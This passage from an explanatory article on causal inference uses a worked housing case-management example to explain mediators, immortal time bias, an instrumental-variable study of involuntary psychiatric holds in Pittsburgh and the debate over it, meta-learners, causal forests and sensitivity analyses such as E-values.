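With a case manager, 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% of clients end up in stable housing. Without one, 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% do, so the effect is the usual 10 points. But an analyst who compares clients with the same arrears finds the same rate with and without a case manager, 70% in one arrears group and 20% in the other, and reports that case management is useless. Arrears are a *mediator*, a step on the path from the treatment to the outcome, and adjusting for them removes the effect the analyst wants to measure. Gutman and colleagues recommend leaving mediators out, as do Tjandra and colleagues.

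Measuring outcomes from the wrong starting point can make a treatment that does nothing appear to have an effect. Suppose case management does no good for a group of 200 severe clients. In the first three months 20% of them lose their homes, and half of the rest do so by the end of the year, leaving 40% housed. The service offers places to 100 of these clients, chosen at random, but there is a three-month wait, and anyone who loses her home during the wait also loses her place.

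Of the 100 clients offered case management, 80 start it, and 40 of those 80 (50%) are still housed at the end of the year. Another 120 clients never had a case manager: the 100 without an offer, of whom 40 stay housed, and the 20 who lost their homes while waiting. Only 40 of these 120 (33%) are still housed. A useless service therefore seems to improve people's chances of staying housed by 17 percentage points, because a client had to keep her home for three months before she could count as treated. Epidemiologists call such a period *immortal time*, since in medical studies the patient has to survive it to count as treated.

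The remedy is to start follow-up for everyone on the day of the decision and to group clients by what staff decided that day. Then 40% of each group stays housed. Gutman and colleagues give another reason to fix this moment in advance. An adviser can use only what is known when she meets the client, so a model that relies on later information would not help her.

### When the duty rota decides

Unconfoundedness is especially hard to defend for involuntary psychiatric hospitalization. National Elf Service's *Involuntary psychiatric patients face prolonged suicide risk post-discharge* notes that involuntary patients are probably more acutely ill than those who agree to be admitted. Psychiatric News' *Patients Treated Involuntarily Following Onset of Psychosis or Mania Have Lower Functioning* (2026) reports a gap in functioning five years after treatment began. This gap could arise because coercion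 harms people, or because doctors coerce people who are already in a worse state. Committing people at random to find out would be unethical.

Researchers can sometimes use an *instrumental variable* instead, which is something that influences who gets the treatment, is unrelated to people's prospects, and affects their outcomes only through the treatment. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, found one in the emergency departments of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When a person is brought in as a possible danger to themselves or others, a physician has two hours to evaluate them and can order a hold of up to five days. The next free physician takes the most urgent case on the list, so luck largely decides who does the evaluation. A lenient physician (at the 5th percentile) hospitalizes 64% of the people they evaluate, and a strict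 one (at the 95th) hospitalizes 93%.

The researchers compared patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day, and who could therefore have seen the same physicians. They left out repeat patients, because hospitals sometimes try to send them back to a physician who knows them. They also left out children and people aged 65 or over, whose families and carers often have a say. This left 16,630 evaluations between 2014 and 2023, 78% of which led to involuntary hospitalization.

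To see how the method works, imagine one strict and one lenient physician who each evaluate 1,000 people. The strict one hospitalizes 930 and the lenient one 640. Since luck decided who saw whom, the two sets of people should be alike. In each set there are about 640 people whom both physicians would hospitalize, 70 whom neither would, and 290 whose treatment depends on which physician they happen to meet. Only those 290 can account for a difference in outcomes. Let Z be 1 for the strict physician and 0 for the lenient one, and suppose that the strict physician's patients face 7.5 more charges for violent crime per 1,000. Then the effect on the people in between is

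(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]) = 0.0075 / 0.29 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. (Here Y = 1 is the bad outcome.) Economists call this a *local average treatment effect*, and the people it describes *compliers*. The actual study used the same logic with 424 physicians and a regression in two stages.

I chose the 7.5 to match what Emanuel and colleagues found.

Among the people in between, 3.3% would have faced a violent-crime charge within three months if released, and hospitalization raised that share by 2.6 percentage points. It also raised the share who died by suicide or overdose from 1.1% to 2.1%. According to a later abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is involuntary hospitalization working?* (2025), hospitalization more than doubled these deaths. An ordinary regression on the same records found no significant effect on either outcome.

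Lost work and housing may be part of the reason. Hospitalization cut these patients' earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter. Among those who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, it raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the following month. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that hospitalization connected patients to outpatient care or got them to take their medication.

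### Whom the result describes

The estimates apply only to cases on which physicians would disagree, which the researchers put at about 43% of those evaluated. A person whom every physician would hospitalize is hospitalized whoever is on duty, so the study has no similar patients who weren't hospitalized to compare her with. Hospitalization might save many such people, but the study could not detect this.

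Nobody can identify which individual cases were judgment calls, either, because each patient saw only one physician. The researchers inferred the disagreement from differences in physicians' commitment rates. A subheading in MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) wrongly attributes "a trail of violence, overdose and suicide" to about 40% of commitments. That figure is the share of cases that were judgment calls, and most of those people neither died nor faced a charge.

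A housing service could use the same design if clients met whichever caseworker was on duty and some caseworkers offered places in case management more readily than others. The service would learn how case management affects clients who would be offered a place by some caseworkers but not by others. It would learn little about the effect on a client in severe difficulty if nearly every caseworker would offer her a place.

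### Objections and replies

Economists call this kind of study an examiner design. It replaces unconfoundedness with other assumptions. One of them, that the physician's habits affect who is hospitalized, is easy to confirm. The writer Freddie deBoer attacked most of the others, and Welle replied to him in an interview with the psychiatrist Awais Aftab.

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts that luck decides who sees whom. Strict physicians might work the shifts on which the sickest people arrive, or a nurse might steer hard cases to a particular colleague. Comparing patients within the same shift pattern deals with much of the worry about schedules. As for steering, patients' recorded traits strongly predicted whether they went into hospital, but did not predict how strict a physician they met (p = 0.25). Welle adds, in Aftab's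 *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, that the traits included the reason for the evaluation and earlier emergency visits. Steering could still bias the result, but only if staff acted on something that these records missed.

deBoer also objects that 48% of the hospitalized patients had a serious mental illness, against 29% of those released. That would ruin a direct comparison of the two groups. The researchers compared the patients of strict physicians with the patients of lenient ones, though, and each of those groups contains both hospitalized and released people. On this point Welle has the better of the argument.

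The design also requires *monotonicity*, meaning that a strict physician would hospitalize anyone a lenient one would. deBoer thinks this is implausible, since one physician may worry most about suicidal talk and another about aggression. There must be some cases like that, but the researchers need the assumption to hold only on average, and they found that physicians who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others. The results were also similar when they let each physician's strictness differ between patients who had attempted suicide and those who had not.

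I find it harder to dismiss

 deBoer's point that physicians do more than decide on hospitalization. They give advice, make referrals and write notes that others read later. The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that none of this affects the outcomes, and no data can prove it. In its favour, different doctors run the psychiatric wards, and the emergency physician's strictness did not predict whether a court extended the stay. That evidence concerns people who went into hospital. Lenient physicians might be better at arranging care for the people they send home, in which case part of the apparent harm of hospitalization would be the benefit of a good discharge. Emanuel and colleagues found no greater use of outpatient services among released patients, which counts against this explanation without excluding it. Even if the restriction fails, people still fared worse for having met a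 stricter physician.

Deaths and violent charges are also rare, and deBoer thinks the sample is too small to study them. Welle replies that if it were, the results would not be statistically significant. This is a fair reply about whether there is an effect, but less so about how large it is, because studies of rare events that reach significance tend to overstate the effect. Small numbers also prevent the researchers from saying who is harmed. A reader of their summary, Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), complained that the effect was not significant for crimes of all kinds or for people whom the police had referred. The researchers replied that the law is concerned with violence and that they had too few cases to compare subgroups.

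deBoer and Welle agree on one thing, which is that the study does not condemn involuntary hospitalization in general. Welle told Public Source, a Pittsburgh news outlet whose story MindSite News republished, that abolishing the system would be "a tragic conclusion", though he thinks the county should hospitalize fewer people in the grey area. In Psychiatry at the Margins' *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, Aftab, who at first refused to believe the results, advises clinicians to discharge a patient when they could reasonably do either. That may be right in Pittsburgh, where physicians hospitalize most of the people they evaluate. Where they hospitalize far fewer, the doubtful cases will be sicker people, and some of them might be better off in hospital.

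### What the county did

Allegheny County DHS (2025), the human services department that employs Welle, responded the week the study came out. It said it was working with hospitals to re-examine how physicians learn to evaluate these cases, and exploring "data-informed tools" to help them decide. It also listed crisis teams, an overnight refuge run by people who have been through a crisis, and a plan for 300 more supportive housing beds. The department was considering assisted outpatient treatment, in which a court orders someone to accept treatment while living at home. Morgan Shields, a public health researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, told Public Source that this was an inappropriate conclusion and that the findings should make people more sceptical about forced treatment.

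The study cannot settle that dispute because it compared involuntary hospitalization only with release and a referral to voluntary care. It did not estimate the effect of court-ordered treatment at home or a night in a refuge. It also could not support a tool that picks which doubtful cases to release. Emanuel and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with a patient's predicted risk, but the results were too noisy to use.

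Better training may also make the next study harder. Alex Jutca, who directs the county's analytics office, said that this study "should not have been possible", since physicians should not differ so much over similar patients. If training makes their decisions more consistent, the county will treat people more fairly, but it will lose the accidental experiment that revealed the harm and will need another way to find out whether the new practice is better.

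## Estimating effects that differ between people

The housing table has only two kinds of client, so an analyst can estimate each CATE by subtracting one percentage from another. Real records also contain many other traits, such as age, debts, health and past evictions. Twenty yes-or-no traits have more than a million possible combinations, and hardly any of the service's 1,000 clients would have the same combination. The analyst therefore needs a statistical model to estimate each CATE from clients who are similar but not identical.

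Ordinary prediction methods cannot estimate a CATE directly, because they learn by comparing their predictions with recorded answers, and no record contains an individual effect. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes recipes, called *meta-learners*, that break the problem into ordinary prediction tasks and then combine the results. Any prediction method can do these tasks, from linear regression to a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees. Every recipe here assumes unconfoundedness and overlap, and none can correct for records that don't meet those assumptions.

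### One model or two

The *S-learner* (S for "single") trains one model, μ(x, t), to predict the outcome from a client's traits and treatment together. The analyst then asks the model for two predictions about the same client, one with treatment and one without, and subtracts:

CATE(x) ≈ μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)

This recipe learns from all the records at once and works well when the treatment does little for most people. But the model takes the treatment as just one more column and may leave it out. Suppose the analyst uses a decision tree that can split the housing clients only once. It will split them by difficulty, because 80% of mild clients and 48% of severe clients end up in stable housing, a wider gap than the one between clients with and without a case manager. The tree then predicts 48% for a severe client whether or not she has a case manager, so the estimated effect is zero. Künzel and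 colleagues note that random forests can also leave out the treatment, as can the *lasso*, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The recipe's estimates therefore tend to be too close to zero.

The *T-learner* (T for "two") trains one model on treated people, μ₁(x), and a separate one on untreated people, μ₀(x), and subtracts their predictions:

CATE(x) ≈ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

With separate models for treated and untreated people, the treatment cannot drop out, but the two models make different mistakes, which end up in the estimated effect. Künzel and colleagues give an example with many untreated people and only ten treated ones, in which the treatment raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1. Outcomes without treatment jump sharply at certain values of a trait. The untreated group is large enough to show the jumps, but with only ten treated people, a careful analyst fits a straight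 line to their outcomes. Subtracting the jagged curve from the straight line gives a jagged estimated effect, so the treatment seems to help some people much more than others.

Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explain why regularizing each model doesn't solve this. The lasso shrinks the two models' coefficients towards zero separately, which can push the difference between them away from zero. The T-learner does well in their simulations when outcomes with and without treatment follow unrelated patterns, which they consider unusual in practice. An S-learner may miss a real difference between clients, but a T-learner's errors may be more dangerous for an agency to act on, because it can estimate a difference that doesn't exist and the agency may then turn people away.

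### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the *X-learner* for records in which one group is much larger than the other. It starts with the two models of the T-learner and uses each to fill in the outcome that the other group is missing. For a treated person, the imputed effect is her actual outcome minus her predicted outcome without treatment, Y − μ₀(x). For an untreated person it is μ₁(x) − Y. The analyst then fits one model to the imputed effects of treated people, τ₁(x), and another to those of untreated people, τ₀(x), and combines them using the propensity score e(x):

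CATE(x) ≈ e(x) × τ₀(x) + (1 − e(x)) × τ₁(x)

Among severe clients in the housing service, a helped client who keeps her home has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and one who loses it has −0.4. There are 200 of each, so the average is 0.1. Of the 100 clients without a case manager, the 40 who kept their homes have an imputed effect of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the 60 who lost them have 0.5, so the average is also 0.1.

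The estimate that relies on the better model gets more weight. With ten treated people, e(x) is tiny, so nearly all the weight goes to τ₁(x), which compares those ten people's outcomes with predictions from a well-estimated model of outcomes without treatment. The jumps cancel, and a simple model fitted to the imputed effects can show that the effect is the same for everyone.

In a large American voting experiment, 38,218 people received a mailing that promised to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and 191,243 did not. With that many people and only seven traits, the method Künzel and colleagues used hardly mattered. The S-learner's and T-learner's estimates had a correlation of 0.99. When the researchers simulated smaller samples from the same data, the X-learner was the most accurate and the T-learner the least. No method was best in all of their wider simulations, but the X-learner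 was never the worst.

The X-learner still depends heavily on the outcome models. Suppose these models smooth over differences between clients and predict that 55% of severe clients will have stable housing with help and 35% without it, when the true figures are 50% and 40%. The true effect is 10 percentage points, but the T-learner estimates 20 and the X-learner estimates 15.

### Working with what is left over

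Nie and Wager's *R-learner* removes the confounding before it looks for differences in the effect. The name refers to residuals and to the economist Peter Robinson, whose 1988 method it extends. The analyst first trains a model m(x) to predict the outcome from traits alone, ignoring treatment, and another to predict the propensity score e(x). Subtracting these predictions from what actually happened leaves two residuals for each person. One measures how much better or worse she did than people like her usually do, and the other how surprising her treatment was. The analyst then looks for the effect function τ(x) that best explains the outcome residuals by the treatment residuals, by minimizing

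Σ [(Y − m(x)) − (T − e(x)) × τ(x)]²

Severe clients have m = 0.48 and e = 0.8. The treatment residual is 0.2 for a client with a case manager and −0.8 for one without, and the outcome residual is 0.52 for a client who is in stable housing and −0.48 for one who is not. The single effect that fits all 500 of them best is

τ = Σ (Y − m)(T − e) / Σ (T − e)² = 8 / 80 = 0.1

This design allows the model of the effect to be simpler than the models of outcomes and treatment. Housing outcomes may depend on dozens of traits in complicated ways even if the benefit of a case manager depends on only one or two. In Nie and Wager's simulations, the R-learner did especially well when the confounding was complicated and the effect simple. In their simulated randomized trial, most methods did reasonably well.

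Overlap is weak if, for example, 98% of a certain kind of client get help. Most of their treatment residuals are then close to zero, and a record from that group carries about a thirteenth of the weight of one from a group in which half get help. The R-learner will still produce an estimate for these clients, so it is easy to miss that the estimate comes mostly from data on other kinds of people.

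### Doubly robust scores

The *doubly robust learner*, or DR-learner, also uses both kinds of model. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, sets out the procedure. The analyst estimates the propensity score and the two outcome models, calculates a score for each person, and then fits a model that predicts the scores from people's traits. The predictions of that last model are the estimated CATEs. The score is

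score = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (T − e(x)) / [e(x)(1 − e(x))] × (Y − μ_T(x))

where μ_T(x) is the predicted outcome under the treatment the person actually had. The difference μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) is the T-learner's estimate. The rest corrects it by the amount the model got this person wrong, and the correction is larger if her treatment was rare for someone like her. For the severe clients, with a propensity of 0.8 and predicted outcomes of 0.5 and 0.4:

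| Severe client | Calculation | Score | Number of clients |
| :--- | :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Case manager, stable housing | 0.1 + 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.725 | 200 |
| Case manager, no stable housing | 0.1 − 0.5 / 0.8 | −0.525 | 200 |
| No case manager, stable housing | 0.1 − 0.6 / 0.2 | −2.9 | 40 |
| No case manager, no stable housing | 0.1 + 0.4 / 0.2 | 2.1 | 60 |

The average is (200 × 0.725 − 200 × 0.525 − 40 × 2.9 + 60 × 2.1) / 500 = 50 / 500 = 0.1, the correct 10 points.

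A client's score is not the effect of help on that client. An individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1, so 2.1 and −2.9 are impossible. The client who scored −2.9 kept her home without help, so a case manager would either have made no difference or caused her to lose it, and nobody can tell which. Her score is so far from zero because only one in five severe clients went without help, so each of them is weighted to represent five. An agency that ranked past clients by their scores, or showed a caseworker a particular client's score, would be using numbers that mostly reflect chance.

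The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right average if either the propensity model or the outcome models are right. With the mistaken predictions of 55% and 35%, the scores of the severe clients still average 10 points as long as the propensity score is right. If the outcome predictions are right, the average is 10 points whatever the propensity score. If the predictions are wrong and the analyst also puts the propensity at 0.7 instead of 0.8, the average is about 11 points, much closer than the T-learner's 20 or the X-learner's 15. Kennedy proves that, in general, the extra error from imperfect models is at most proportional to the error of the propensity model multiplied by the error of the outcome models, which is very small when both errors are small.

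That protection does not extend to hidden confounding. Weak overlap is also more dangerous here than in the R-learner. Where 98% of clients get help, the score multiplies the prediction error for an unhelped client by 50, so if one such client does badly by chance, the estimate can change for everyone like her.

### Why the models must not see their own answers

A flexible model can partly memorize the records it learned from. In the extreme case it reproduces every outcome exactly, so Y − μ_T(x) is zero for everyone, the correction disappears, and the doubly robust score reduces to the T-learner's estimate. Memorization also shrinks the R-learner's residuals towards zero, leaving no variation to explain.

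*Cross-fitting* prevents this by making each person's predictions with models that were not trained on that person's record. The housing analyst could divide the 1,000 clients at random into five groups of 200. She trains the propensity and outcome models on four groups and uses them to make predictions for the fifth, then repeats this until every group has predictions. The final step can then use all 1,000 clients. Nie and Wager typically use five or ten groups. If some clients came to the service more than once, all of a client's records should go into the same group. Otherwise, a model might be trained on some of a client's records and then used to make predictions for her others.

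### Causal forests

A *causal forest* is a random forest adapted to look for differences in effects. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager developed the version that most analysts use, and Sverdrup and colleagues explain it in their 2025 tutorial for psychiatric researchers. It works like this:

1. Predict each person's outcome and treatment from her traits, and take the residuals, as in the R-learner. In a randomized trial the analyst already knows the treatment probabilities and supplies them.
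2. Draw a random part of the records. For every trait and every possible cut, such as under and over 25 years old, estimate the effect on each side from the residuals. Keep the cut that makes the two effects differ most.
3. Split each side again in the same way, until the groups are small.
4. Grow many such trees from different random parts of the records.
5. For a new client, count how often each earlier client lands in the same final group as she does, and use these counts as weights αᵢ(x) in the residual formula:

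CATE(x) ≈ Σ αᵢ(x)(Yᵢ − m(xᵢ))(Tᵢ − e(xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Tᵢ − e(xᵢ))²

An ordinary random forest splits the records where *outcomes* differ most, so it picks out traits that predict risk even if they are unrelated to benefit. Many causal forests choose the splits with one half of the records and estimate the effects with the other half, which statisticians call *honesty*. Without it, the forest would choose a split because the difference in effects there happened to look large, and then report that same exaggerated difference.

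### Which soldiers could withstand combat stress

Sverdrup and colleagues demonstrate the method on 2,542 American soldiers who served in Afghanistan between 2012 and 2014. The treatment is low combat stress, the alternative is high combat stress, and the good outcome is not having post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after coming home. Of the 1,000 soldiers under high stress, 96 developed PTSD, compared with 36 of the 1,542 under low stress. After adjusting for 410 characteristics recorded before deployment, they estimate that low stress reduces the risk of PTSD by 6.3 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1 point. Most propensity scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, so overlap was good.

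To find out whether the effect varied, they trained a causal forest on 60% of the soldiers and used it to predict effects for the remaining 40%. They then sorted those soldiers into four equal groups by predicted effect and estimated the average effect in each group with doubly robust scores. The effect was close to zero in the lowest group and large and statistically significant in the highest. The effect among the top fifth was about 11 points higher than the overall average, with a standard error of about 5. They calculate that sparing the 500 soldiers with the highest predicted effects from high stress would prevent about 90 cases of PTSD. If the army chose soldiers at random, it would have to spare 1,300 to prevent as many.

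The soldiers who stood to gain most had more symptoms of anxiety, depression and earlier trauma before they left. Ranking soldiers by their predicted *risk* of PTSD under high stress worked as well as the causal forest's ranking (p = 0.8 for the difference). Ranking them by total symptom score alone also worked as well. The test group of about 1,000 soldiers was too small to prove that the three rankings are equally good, but the results give no reason to prefer the more complicated causal forest. An agency that already has a simple symptom questionnaire should try that first.

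There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The army used the same survey, taken after the soldiers returned, to measure combat stress and identify PTSD. A soldier with PTSD may remember or report more traumatic events than a healthy comrade who went through the same things, which would make stress look more harmful than it was. The proposed use also differs from the treatment in the data. Sverdrup and colleagues suggest that commanders might hold back the less resilient soldiers, but everyone in the sample was deployed, and a low-stress deployment is not the same as staying at home.

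### How many people it takes

The doubly robust scores of the 500 severe clients have a standard deviation of 1.23, so their average has a standard error of 1.23 / √500 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −1 to 21 points, so even with 500 clients the service could not rule out that case management has no effect for this group. About four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 clients who had no case manager. A large number of records can therefore still give an imprecise estimate if nearly everyone in them had the same treatment.

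Showing that an effect differs between groups takes far more people than showing that it exists. If an analyst splits a sample into two equally variable halves, the estimated difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many people. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, having the same chance of detecting it takes sixteen times as many. In the housing service, the difference between severe and mild clients is unusually large, 10 points against an average effect of 5, but the service would still need about 4,000 clients for an 80% chance of detecting it.

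That is for two groups chosen in advance. If the analyst wanted separate estimates for ten kinds of severe client, with 50 people in each, each estimate would have a standard error of about 17 points. A flexible model does better by sharing information between similar groups, but only if the effect varies smoothly or depends on few traits.

Nie and Wager tested this on data from a study of phone calls that urged people to vote. The calls had made almost no difference, so the researchers could add an artificial effect to the data and know the true answer. They set the effect to zero for people who had not voted in 2000 and to a reduction of roughly 25 points for a 50-year-old who had. With data on 100,000 people, an R-learner that used the lasso for its final step was typically wrong by about 2 points. One that used *boosting*, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees,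 was wrong by 3.5 points. A third method, which used flexible trees for everything, was wrong by more than 6. The simplest model of the effect was the most accurate, even though the sample was a hundred times larger than the housing service's. In *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*, Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) likewise advise that simple models such as linear regression are often better for small samples.

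National administrative records can be large enough to show whether effects differ between people. *Active Labour Market Policies for the Long-Term Unemployed* (Goller, Harrer and colleagues, 2021) applied a modified causal forest to data on more than 300,000 mostly long-term unemployed people in Germany to estimate the effects of job-search training, a programme to remove obstacles to employment, and a private placement service. On average, a programme gave women 26 to 54 extra days of regular work over the next three years, and men 35 to 45. Women gained more where the local job market was better. The effects were fairly similar for all kinds of men, and with so many people in the study, this suggests that the effects really are similar rather than that the study was too small to detect differences. The researchers had planned to include a fourth programme, short internships in firms, but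 dropped it when a placebo test indicated hidden confounding. They suspected that employers were picking people they would have hired anyway.

### Do pretrained models do better?

Since 2025, researchers have released *causal foundation models*, which are meant to make the choice between recipes unnecessary. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes how developers simulate a huge number of datasets in which they know every effect, and train a neural network to recover the effects from the records alone. An analyst can then give the network her own records and get estimates without further training. This is fast and requires little expertise, but as Stith and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates still depend on unconfoundedness.

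The developers' own tests were encouraging. *Do-PFN* (2025) reports that the Do-PFN model beat established meta-learners on six simulated case studies. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces another model, CausalFM, and reports that it was competitive on ten simulated datasets. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), by the developers of TabPFN, a pretrained model for ordinary prediction from tables, reports that pretrained methods took the first seven places on a benchmark built from real trial data.

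Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, and no method was consistently best. They tested the methods on partly simulated data, where they knew the true effects, and on outcomes measured *before* treatment in real trials, where the true effect had to be zero for everyone. The table gives mean squared errors from three of their tests. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a column.

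| Estimator | Health data with simulated outcomes | Job-training data, simulated (millions) | Pennsylvania job-bonus trial, true effect zero |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| S-learner with TabPFN | 1.25 | 415 | 0.0015 |
| X-learner with TabPFN | 1.11 | 456 | 0.0237 |
| DR-learner with TabPFN | 1.17 | 42.8 | 0.0247 |
| Causal forest | 8.30 | 439 | 0.0110 |
| CausalPFN (pretrained) | 3.24 | 44.0 | 0.0166 |
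| CausalFM (pretrained) | 23.56 | 423 | 0.0023 |
| Do-PFN (pretrained) | 31.48 | 373 | 0.0177 |

The choice of recipe still mattered when the same pretrained model made all the predictions. The three TabPFN learners were about equally good on the health data. On the job-training data, the X-learner's error was more than ten times the DR-learner's. Those data combine people from a training programme with a comparison group from a national household survey. An agency's records are likely to have the same difficulty, because the people it helped differ a great deal from those it did not. (The errors varied widely from one simulation to the next, and a neural network called CFRNet did better still on these data.)

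The S-learner did best of the three in the Pennsylvania trial, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because its estimates tend towards zero and the right answer in that trial was zero. The same tendency would make it miss a real effect.

A newer comparison, *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026), gives CausalPFN the second-best average rank for CATEs but finds it weaker at estimating average effects. Older estimators were the best on some datasets and poor on others. An agency therefore can't choose a method from published rankings, which may not hold for its own data.

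The service can run its own comparison instead. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) recommends using simulations to choose a meta-learner, since nobody can observe the true CATE in real data. The housing analyst could keep the real data on her clients' traits and who got help, simulate outcomes with an effect she has chosen, and see which estimator recovers it. She should include a version in which case management helps everyone equally, to see how often each method reports differences that don't exist. With 1,000 clients, she may find that no method can reliably distinguish more than two or three groups. In that case the service should give its caseworkers two or three estimates, with their margins of error, rather than a different number for every client.

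## Measuring how much hidden confounding would change the advice

An analyst can't tell from the records alone whether they omit an important confounder, but can calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse the recommendation. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. The advice is fairly safe if only a very strong factor could reverse it, but if a modest one could, the adviser should know that before she talks to the client.

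The first formal sensitivity analysis concerned smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the link, which seemed unlikely. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) contrasts this with research on beta carotene. A 1990 review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that dietary carotenoids, such as beta carotene, reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that people who take vitamins tend to be healthier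 and better off to begin with.

### A 10-point gain from help that does nothing

Suppose case management has no effect on severe clients. Some of them have relatives who would lend them rent money or a spare room, but the service does not record this. After a year, 60% of severe clients with such family support are in stable housing, compared with 20% of those without it, whether or not they have a case manager. Suppose also that clients with family support are more likely to get a case manager, perhaps because a relative drives them to the interview.

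| Severe clients | With a case manager | Without one | Odds of having one | Stable housing after a year |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Family support | 300 | 50 | 6 to 1 | 60% |
| No family support | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 | 20% |
| All | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 | 48% |

Of the clients with a case manager, 75% have family support, so 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% end up in stable housing. Of those without one, 50% have family support, so 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% do. These figures match the service's records. The whole 10-point gain appears even though case management has no effect, and no analysis of those records could distinguish this from a situation in which it works.

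### How strong is family support?

*Rosenbaum's gamma*, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits how far the odds of treatment can differ between two people, i and j, whose records look the same:

1/Γ ≤ odds(i) / odds(j) ≤ Γ

Supported clients have treatment odds of 6 and unsupported clients have odds of 2, so Γ, the ratio of the two, is 3. Researchers mostly use Γ with matched pairs of one treated and one untreated person. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the chance that a given member of the pair was the one treated then lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). In a randomized trial that chance would be 50%, but with a Γ of 3 it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The analyst raises Γ until they can no longer rule out that the treatment has no effect. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) applies this method to Chilean pupils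 who had to repeat a school year, which seemed to make them less likely to repeat another. That conclusion would hold even if pupils with matching records differed by up to 34% in their odds of being held back the first time.

The *marginal sensitivity model* compares a person's odds with the average odds among everyone who has the same recorded characteristics. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, write it as

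1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

where e(x) is the ordinary propensity score and e(x, u) is what it would be if the analyst could also see the hidden factor u. Severe clients as a whole have odds of 4. Family support multiplies this by 1.5, and its absence divides it by 2, so Λ is 2. The same factor therefore measures 3 on one scale and 2 on the other, and readers who compare studies need to check which scale each one used.

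Neither scale takes account of how much the hidden factor affects the outcome. The *E-value* does. It rests on a limit that Ding and VanderWeele derived in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). Let a be the ratio of the factor's frequency among treated people to its frequency among untreated people, and d the ratio of the success rate with the factor to the success rate without it. Hidden confounding can then inflate the observed ratio of success rates by at most

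B = (a × d) / (a + d − 1)

For family support, a = 75/50 = 1.5 and d = 60/20 = 3, so B is about 1.29. The observed ratio is 50/40 = 1.25, which is within that limit. The E-value is the strength that would be just enough if a and d were equal:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.8

where RR is the observed ratio. By the same formula, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) notes, a treatment that seemed to double the success rate would have an E-value of 3.4.

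When the E-value is 1.8, a confounder with one ratio below 1.8 can still explain the whole gain if its other ratio is high enough. Family support is only 1.5 times as common among the helped clients, but it does so because it has such a large effect on housing. The E-value also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. Clients without a case manager were 60/50 = 1.2 times as likely to lose their homes, which gives an E-value of 1.7 for the same data.

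VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, ask researchers to also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For severe clients, the interval runs from about −1 to 21 points. Because it includes zero, that E-value is 1, which means chance alone could explain the gain. They were responding to a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values. Of these, 33 gave an E-value only for the main estimate, and only 34 named a particular confounder that might be missing.

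### How far the estimate could move

Once the analyst sets a limit on hidden confounding, she can replace the single estimate with a range. With Λ = 2, any potential outcome must be between half and twice as common among helped clients as among unhelped ones.

Of the severe clients who had no case manager, 40% were in stable housing and 60% were not. If the helped clients had gone without help, at least 20% of them would have been in stable housing (half of 40%) and at least 30% would not (half of 60%). Their success rate without help is therefore between 20% and 70%. Since they make up 80% of the group, the average success rate without help is between

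0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

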